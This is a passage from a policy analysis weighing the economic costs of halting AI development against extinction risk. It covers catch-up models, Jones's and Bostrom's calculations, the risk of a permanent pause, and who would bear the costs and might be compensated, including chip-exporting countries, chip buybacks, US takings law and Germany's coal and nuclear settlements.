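| 5% for ten years, then 4% | None | 0.7 years |
| 4% | 9% | 2.6 years |
| 3% | 29% | 5.2 years |

Whether AI could catch up depends largely on whether compute kept growing during the halt. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) measures the research that a developer misses during a pause as

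C = e^(γ(z+δ)) − e^(γz)

where γ is the growth rate of research capacity, z is when the pause starts and δ is how long it lasts. Suppose capacity doubles every year and the developer stops all work for the first year. That forgoes one unit of research (2¹ − 2⁰). A milestone due after two years takes three units and arrives about four months late. One due after five years takes 31 units and arrives only 16 days late, because by then the developer can do the missing unit in 16 days. If capacity did not grow, both would be a full year late.

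AI could therefore catch up quickly after a training cap that let chip production continue, but not after a production halt. The economy would take longer to catch up, since companies would still have to learn to use the technology.

A fast recovery would also bring back the danger of an overhang. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* presents a model in which a pause lowers total risk if it starts early but raises it if it starts after about month 13. The model assumes that danger rises in proportion to the speed of progress. If danger rises faster, catching up could add to the risk. The kind of halt that sacrifices the least growth may therefore be the most likely to end in a dangerous rush.

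### Weighing growth against extinction

Economists can compare lost income with a risk of death by asking how much people will pay to reduce that risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the value of about $10 million per statistical life that US government agencies apply to safety rules. At that value, people will pay about $100 each to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. They should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year of US output per person, to avoid a 1 per cent chance. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 per cent.

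Jones assumes that AI development continues and asks what share of output (s) people should spend on making it safer:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here δ is the risk of extinction and v is the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 times a year's consumption. η measures how well the spending works, so that a 1 per cent rise in spending reduces the risk by η per cent of its level. With a risk of 1 per cent and η at a cautious 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent.

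Jones then ran 10 million simulations, in which the risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent and spending could remove anywhere from none to all of it. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 per cent of output each year. In 33 per cent of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending reduced it too little. Jones gave no weight to future generations in these simulations. Valuing one future generation the same size as today's population raised the average to 18.4 per cent. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount "is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

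Jones's average of 8 per cent looks too high by his own method. In his central case, people spend 15.8 per cent of output a year for ten years, or about $134,000 each in total, to reduce the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $33,000 each. The model appears to compare the benefit with one year's spending instead of ten. If all ten years were counted, 15.8 per cent would be about right for a risk of 10 per cent, and a risk of 1 per cent would justify no spending in the central case. Jones's general point still holds for people who put the risk well above 1 per cent, but his average does not show how much output is worth losing to a halt.

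A simpler calculation avoids the problem. Ten million dollars is about 118 times US output per person, so a halt breaks even if

fall in extinction risk = cost in years of income ÷ 118

| What the halt costs | Years of income | Break-even fall in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 points of growth for five years, never made up | 0.2 | 0.2 points |
| 2 points for five years, made up over the next ten | 0.7 | 0.6 points |
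| 2 points for five years, never made up | 2.6 | 2.2 points |
| 3.8 points for five years, never made up | 4.7 | 4.0 points |
| Agent World, until 2045 | 1.2–2.8 | 1.0–2.4 points |

The first four rows count losses over 30 years. The last uses Sytsma's estimate of the safety benefits needed to justify staying in Tool World. His estimate is fairly low because he discounts future income by 8 per cent a year and stops counting in 2045. If the gap in growth continued after that, his estimate would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 years of output, and the break-even fall in risk would rise to between 2 and 6.5 points.

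Somebody who puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent should be reluctant to support a halt, because even removing half that risk would be worth only 0.6 years of income, less than the cost in every row of the table but the first. If the risk is 10 per cent, removing half of it would be worth 5.9 years of income, more than any cost in the table. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question.

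However, the halt would have to reduce the danger, not just postpone it. More spending on safety can make AI a little safer, but five years without new AI would achieve little if the same race then resumed with the same methods. Postponement alone would still be worth something. If a life with 40 years remaining is valued at ten million dollars, each of those years is worth about three years of income. If there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, delaying that by five years adds half a year to life expectancy, worth about 1.5 years of income.

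These figures are based on American incomes and a value of life that economists derive from much smaller risks. They also leave out any lives AI might save. Jones found in an earlier paper that large risks can be worth taking if AI also helps people live longer.

### Lives that AI medicine might save

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to draw attention to the risk of extinction from AI, now compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026). About 170,000 people die every day, or 310 million in five years, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

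Suppose people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Building it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 per cent, since 3 per cent of 1,400 is about 40. If it added only 20 years to the original 40, the chance would have to be below 33 per cent.

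Waiting may make superintelligence safer, so Bostrom also calculates the best time to launch it. If the risk starts at p and falls at a rate r each year, the best delay in his simplest model is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln(p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁))

where m₀ is today's yearly risk of death (1 in 40) and m₁ is the risk afterwards (1 in 1,400). If safety research cuts the danger by a tenth each year, the best delay is none for a starting risk of 10 per cent, eight months for 20 per cent and about nine years for 50 per cent. Even after those nine years, the model recommends a launch with a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone.

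Under the same assumptions, about 12 per cent of the people now alive would die during a five-year halt, so the halt would have to achieve enough to outweigh those deaths.

| Life expectancy after a safe launch | Risk if launched now | Risk after the halt must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 20% | 10% |
| 1,400 years | 10% | No reduction is enough |
| 60 years | 20% | 18% |
| 60 years | 10% | 7% |

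The case against a halt therefore depends heavily on superintelligence soon making lives enormously longer. Bostrom accepts that waiting would do much less harm if effective treatments for ageing were developed without superintelligence. The 2025 draft would exempt specialised AI for drug discovery, so some research on these treatments could continue during a halt, though perhaps more slowly.

Bostrom's more complicated models usually favour reaching human-level AI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can test the real system. Plan A's pause in the mid-2030s fits this advice better than a hardware halt now. But governments could not improvise a pause, because they would first need to know where the chips were and have inspectors in place.

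In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom considers only the personal well-being of people alive today, many of whom also care whether humanity survives. Haggstrom doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom does not discuss consent.

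Whether a halt is worth the lost growth depends most on how much weight future generations get. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, written by a critic of that case, describes the usual reasoning that extinction would prevent all future generations from living, so even a small reduction in risk outweighs what people alive now would lose from delay. On this view, a halt of five years or even fifty could easily be worthwhile. Bostrom once made a similar argument.

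Another reader pointed out that Bostrom's first model would rate a plan to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years just as highly, though almost everyone would find such a plan monstrous. Bostrom replied that the model shows only how life expectancy changes, not which risks are acceptable. In the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he added that concern for existing people alone is only one part of the more complicated view he would endorse all things considered. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it means the calculation cannot settle whether to have a halt.

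### A pause that never ends

Bostrom also fears that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, because people might keep deciding to wait just a little longer. The officials in charge would seldom be very old or very ill, so they would have little personal reason to hurry, and their successors could find their own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would normally prevent this, but he worries more about a tightly enforced international ban, under which development could not continue anywhere.

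The usual reply is that such a ban would be too hard to maintain. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on an earlier version of his concern, argues that it would be extremely hard to get everyone to pause and to keep them paused indefinitely. It puts the chance of a permanent pause above 1 per cent but below 10, assuming advanced AI is not too difficult to build and civilisation does not collapse first. A ban would also become harder to enforce each year as algorithms improved.

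Even a small chance that a halt becomes permanent matters a great deal on Bostrom's assumptions. A halt might lower the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points but have a 5 per cent chance of never ending. For somebody who expects superintelligence to bring 1,400-year lives, a permanent ban is nearly as bad as extinction, so that 5 per cent chance cancels almost half the benefit. Somebody who cares mainly about future generations would worry much less, because people living under a ban could still change their minds.

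The 2025 draft has an unlimited duration and two vetoes, which are the features that worry Bostrom. Under a fixed term of the kind Finke recommends, the halt would end unless governments agreed again to continue it.

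## Who would bear the costs, and could they be compensated?

Shareholders in American technology companies would lose the most money from a severe restriction on compute, but South Korea and Taiwan would lose more relative to the size of their economies. Governments could afford to buy the world's AI chips, but they could not realistically compensate everyone for lost profits, and American law would rarely require them to.

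### Losses within a country

The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of household-owned shares, according to the Federal Reserve, so they would bear most of any fall in share prices. Pension savers would lose less in total but might miss the money more. A saver with $200,000 in a pension, 60 per cent of it in an index fund of American shares, would lose about $33,000 at first if shares fell by 27.8 per cent, as in the investor's model of a pause. A 30-year-old would have decades to make that up, but somebody about to retire would not. If an employer or a state government had promised a fixed pension, the employer or taxpayers would have to cover the shortfall.

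Lenders' losses would depend on the type of restriction. Some cloud companies have borrowed against their chips. After an AI-compute shutdown, a lender who seized those chips could not legally run them or sell them to anyone who planned to run them. A production halt would instead raise the chips' value, making the loans safer.

Among workers, builders would be affected first. *After the AI Crash* (2026) counts more than 3,000 data centres planned or under construction in the United States. Building a large site can employ over a thousand people, but running it takes only one or two hundred, so most of the lost jobs would be on cancelled projects.

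Some local governments also depend on data centres for tax revenue. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more of them than anywhere else in the world, they provide nearly half of property-tax revenue. Much of this comes from a tax on the computers inside, so the county would lose money if owners removed their AI chips, even if every building stayed open.

Businesses that rely on AI would lose little at first under a training cap. A shutdown would leave companies that sell AI applications with nothing to sell, and companies that had replaced staff with AI would have to hire people again.

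### Who might gain

The best evidence of a gain is for electricity customers. PJM runs the power grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States and holds auctions to make sure it will have enough power stations. Its independent monitor recalculated the 2025–26 auction without data centres and found that their demand had added $9.3 billion to the cost, or about $140 for each person served. That figure covers all data centres, not only those for AI. Customers would gain most if governments acted before utilities built new power stations and lines. If data centres closed afterwards, the remaining customers might have to pay for equipment that nobody needed.

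The gain to workers is much less certain. Some studies find that companies are hiring fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, while others find no clear effect. A training cap would protect workers only from future models, since companies could keep replacing staff with current ones. A shutdown would protect more jobs, but slower growth would hold back many of the same workers' wages. The investor who modelled a pause still expects voters' fears about jobs to create significant pressure for a strict pause.

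A production halt would also benefit the companies that already own AI chips, because they could charge customers more to use the chips. It would be odd to compensate these companies for the halt without counting this gain.

### The countries that depend on chips

South Korea has the most to lose among the large chip exporters. Its exports equal about half of its economy, and in November they reached $121.6 billion, double the figure a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026). Chips made up 51.8 per cent of those exports, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*.

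Export figures include the cost of imported parts, so an industry's share of the economy is a better measure of dependence. Information-technology manufacturing grew from 9 per cent of South Korea's economy in 2025 to over 20 per cent in 2026, mostly because chip prices soared (홍, 2026, *한은 성장률 '확' 높인 이유⋯"IT 제조업 비중 2배 이상 ↑"*). The Bank of Korea thinks only very extreme circumstances could return the share to 9 per cent, but an AI-compute shutdown might be extreme enough. If it did and the rest of the economy stayed the same size, national income would fall by about 12 per cent.

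Most of that would be a windfall the country had enjoyed for only a year. The bank also says the boom has had little effect on other industries so far and that chipmaking creates few jobs. The loss would therefore fall first on the chipmakers' shareholders, their well-paid staff and the government's tax revenue.

The Bank of Korea has also modelled a milder shock, in which AI investment is delayed, credit tightens and Chinese factories sell more memory. *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러"* (홍, 2026) reports that South Korean growth would then be 3.4 per cent in 2027 instead of 4.1, and 2.1 per cent in 2028 instead of 3.0. Exports would still exceed $1 trillion in 2027. These estimates are a reasonable guide to the effect of a training cap that slowed orders for new chips, but they greatly understate the effect of stopping those orders.

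Taiwan exports AI servers as well as chips. Two categories of electronics made up 83 per cent of its exports in October, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan's October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge* (2026). Chips alone brought in $31.2 billion (何 (2026), in *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高*), and the category that includes AI servers brought in $47.6 billion. The Taiwanese research institute TIER expects the economy to grow by 12.3 per cent in 2026 and says AI suppliers are getting most of the gains. Many Taiwanese also believe that the world's need for their chips helps deter a Chinese invasion, and money could not replace that protection.

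The Netherlands is much less dependent. Economists at the bank ING think ASML may reach 2.2 per cent of the Dutch economy in 2026 (DutchReview's *ASML now accounts for 2.2% of the Dutch economy*). The whole chip sector employed 43,000 people in 2025, up from 23,000 in 2019 (Statistics Netherlands' *Semiconductor sector in the Netherlands was worth €46 billion in 2025*). The losses would be concentrated around Eindhoven, where ASML, the chipmaker NXP and their suppliers produce more than 12 per cent of Dutch exports (IO+'s *Dutch industry grows thanks to AI and chips despite wars*). The government would also undo its own policy, because national and local authorities have put €2.5 billion into the region to persuade ASML to stay (NPO Radio 1's *Hoe belangrijk is ASML voor Nederland?*).

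Dutch ministers have already objected to a much smaller loss. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would tighten limits on selling chipmaking machines to China. JP Morgan analysts estimate that it would cut ASML's revenue by 10 per cent and its earnings per share by about 12 per cent, according to Pascoe's *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%* (2026). A tenth of ASML's business is worth roughly 0.2 per cent of the Dutch economy. *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026) reports that ministers were in Washington in June, for the second time in a short period, to discuss a bill of this kind.

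### Buying the chips

Krueger, who wants to dismantle the compute supply chain, suggests that governments buy out the companies they close. They would also pay anyone who handed in chips that inspectors had not found, perhaps much more than the chips were worth.

As a simple estimate, 20 million H100-equivalents at $30,000 each would cost $600 billion new, or about $300 billion if they were on average halfway through their useful life.

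All three inputs are now out of date. The world had 21.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026). Nvidia is on course to add 23 million in 2026. If it still supplies about two-thirds of new computing power, all suppliers together will add about 35 million, bringing the stock to about 56 million by the end of the year.

The price per H100-equivalent has fallen. Fortune (2026) put the price of an Nvidia AI chip at over $30,000 in April, but if a new chip does the work of 2.3 H100s, each H100-equivalent costs about $13,000.

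The chips are also newer than the simple estimate assumes. The world's stock tripled in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and will have more than doubled again in 2026, so the average chip is about a year old. Epoch AI thinks a typical chip lasts three to six years, so the average chip has between two-thirds and five-sixths of its life left.

| | Simple estimate | Current inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stock in H100-equivalents | 20 million | 56 million |
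| Price of each when new | $30,000 | $13,000 |
| Cost of the whole stock when new | $600 billion | $730 billion |
| Share of useful life remaining | One half | Two-thirds to five-sixths |
| Cost of buying it back | $300 billion | $480–600 billion |

Buying every chip in the world would cost about half a per cent of the world's yearly output, which is less than the four largest cloud companies plan to invest in 2026. But that would pay only for the chips, and not for the buildings and cooling equipment, the chip factories, the more than $3 trillion that five large companies have promised to spend in later years, or anyone's lost profits. In the investor's model, American shareholders lose $20 trillion at first. Buying the chips would compensate for about 3 per cent of that.

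Paying extra for hidden chips would be cheap by comparison. If inspectors missed 1.5 per cent of the stock, or 840,000 H100-equivalents, paying double for them would cost $22 billion. But if hidden chips fetched twice the price of declared ones, owners would hide their chips. Governments could avoid this by offering everyone the same price and lowering it every month, or by rewarding people who report somebody else's chips. They would also have to stop chip production before the buyback, or factories would make new chips to sell to them.

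### When American law requires payment

The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation", so it would almost certainly have to pay for any AI chips it seized. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop without paying for it.

Owners would have a much weaker claim to compensation if the law let them keep their chips but restricted how they used them. Courts usually weigh how much owners lose, whether they could reasonably have expected to use the property that way, and what kind of action the government has taken. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court said the government must normally compensate owners when a rule makes their land worthless. It added that owners of movable goods should expect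 that new rules might make them worthless.

The closest precedent may be a 1942 order that closed most American gold mines so that miners and equipment could go to more urgent work during the Second World War. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that they were owed nothing because the government had not taken over the mines.

It would be harder to predict whether owners would be compensated if they were ordered to destroy their chips. In 2019 the US government made owners destroy or hand in bump stocks, which let rifles fire faster, and a federal appeals court rejected a claim for compensation. But that court relied on an existing ban on machine guns, and no similar law covers AI chips. The Supreme Court later struck down the bump-stock rule for a reason unrelated to compensation.

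| Government action | Would US law require compensation? |
|---|---|
| Training cap | Very unlikely |
| AI-chip production halt | Unlikely, especially if factories can make other chips |
| Ban on running installed chips | Probably not, but owners would have a case |
| Order to destroy chips | Uncertain |
| Seizure of chips | Yes, at market value |

Measures that leave chips with their owners therefore cost taxpayers the least, but they also allow the shortest breakout time.

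Even when the government has to pay, it normally owes the market value of what it took and nothing for lost business. In 1923 the Supreme Court rejected a claim from a company that lost a valuable contract because the government requisitioned the steel it was due to buy. By the same reasoning, a company that built data centres for Anthropic probably could not recover the rent it expected.

### What investment treaties add

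Many countries have signed treaties that let foreign investors take a government to international arbitration. Arbitrators can award compensation when a rule destroys an investment's value, even if the government seizes nothing, and they sometimes include lost profits. An American company with a data centre abroad might therefore recover more than it could at home.

Governments have a good defence against investment treaty claims if they act in good faith to protect the public and treat foreign and local companies alike. In 2016, for example, arbitrators rejected Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay over its strict rules on cigarette packets. Some countries, including the United States and China, also have no investment treaty with each other. Countries that joined a compute agreement could rule out these claims among themselves, as most European Union members did in 2020 when they agreed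 to end their investment treaties with one another.

### Germany's coal and nuclear plants

In 2011, months after extending the lives of its nuclear plants, Germany responded to the Fukushima disaster by deciding to close them all by the end of 2022. Its constitutional court ruled in 2016 that the closures were not expropriation, because the state had not acquired the plants. It also ruled that the owners were owed some compensation for electricity that earlier laws had entitled them to produce, and for money they had spent because of the extension.

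The government settled the ten-year dispute in 2021 for about €2.4 billion. Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company, received €1.4 billion and dropped an arbitration claim for €4.7 billion. RWE received €880 million, and two other companies shared the rest.

Germany agreed in advance on payments for closing coal plants. A 2020 law set 2038 as the final date for coal power and promised €4.35 billion to owners of plants that burn lignite, a soft brown coal, with €2.6 billion for RWE and up to €1.75 billion for LEAG. Many owners of hard-coal plants instead had to bid for payments, which went to those willing to close for the least money. The first auction closed 4.8 gigawatts of capacity for €317 million. Critics thought the lignite payments were too generous because some of the plants might soon have lost money anyway.

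Germany also promised coal regions up to €40 billion for new industries, transport and research, nine times as much as the lignite companies received. A similar policy for AI would direct more money to places like Eindhoven and Loudoun County than to shareholders. The auctions are worth copying too, because chip owners know better than officials the lowest price they would accept.

Buying the world's AI chips, however, would cost roughly 70 times as much as Germany's nuclear settlement and lignite payments combined. Germany was also closing old plants in an industry with fairly predictable profits, whereas AI companies and governments would disagree by trillions of dollars about what the companies would have earned.

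American politicians may not want to pay the AI industry anything. In November 2025 David Sacks, Donald Trump's adviser on AI, promised "no federal bailout for AI" (Tangermann, *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*). Sacks was talking about companies that failed in the market. A company closed by law has a better claim to compensation, but voters may not care about the difference.

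### Paying countries to join

Governments could also compensate each other. A fund under the Montreal Protocol has paid developing countries more than $4 billion to give up CFCs and similar gases. The fund works partly because most of the money pays for particular projects, such as converting a fridge factory, and donors can check the results.

Replacing South Korea's chip income would cost far more. Making up a loss of 12 per cent of its $2 trillion economy would take around $240 billion a year, while rich countries spent about $210 billion on all foreign aid in 2024. South Korea would more likely settle for a smaller package, such as help for its chip regions, better access to foreign markets and a vote on how the agreement works.

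Access to AI could be part of that package, as it is in both Plan A and MIRI's agreement. Access might be worth more than cash to a country with little AI hardware. It would not work under a shutdown, because there would be no AI services left to share.

Reluctant governments would have good reason to doubt promises of compensation. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of its Yasuní rainforest in the ground if other countries paid it $3.6 billion, about half of what the oil was worth. It had received about $13 million by 2013, when it abandoned the plan and allowed drilling. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea two nuclear reactors and yearly shipments of oil in return for freezing its plutonium programme. Construction fell years behind, and the deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

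Compensation is also hard to time. A country that receives all the money at the start has less reason to keep complying, while one that receives yearly payments has to trust every future US Congress to approve them. Governments could put several years' money into a fund that neither side controls, which would pay out a portion after each successful inspection.

Access to AI services as compensation has a similar weakness, since whoever runs the data centres could cut a country off. Putting some of the chips on its territory would reassure the country, but it could then seize them.

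Taiwan and South Korea would have some power to enforce the bargain while their factories were still standing, because they could restart production if the payments stopped. They would lose that power once they dismantled the factories, so a plan like Krueger's would have to pay them much more in advance than an agreement that only kept the factories from making AI chips.
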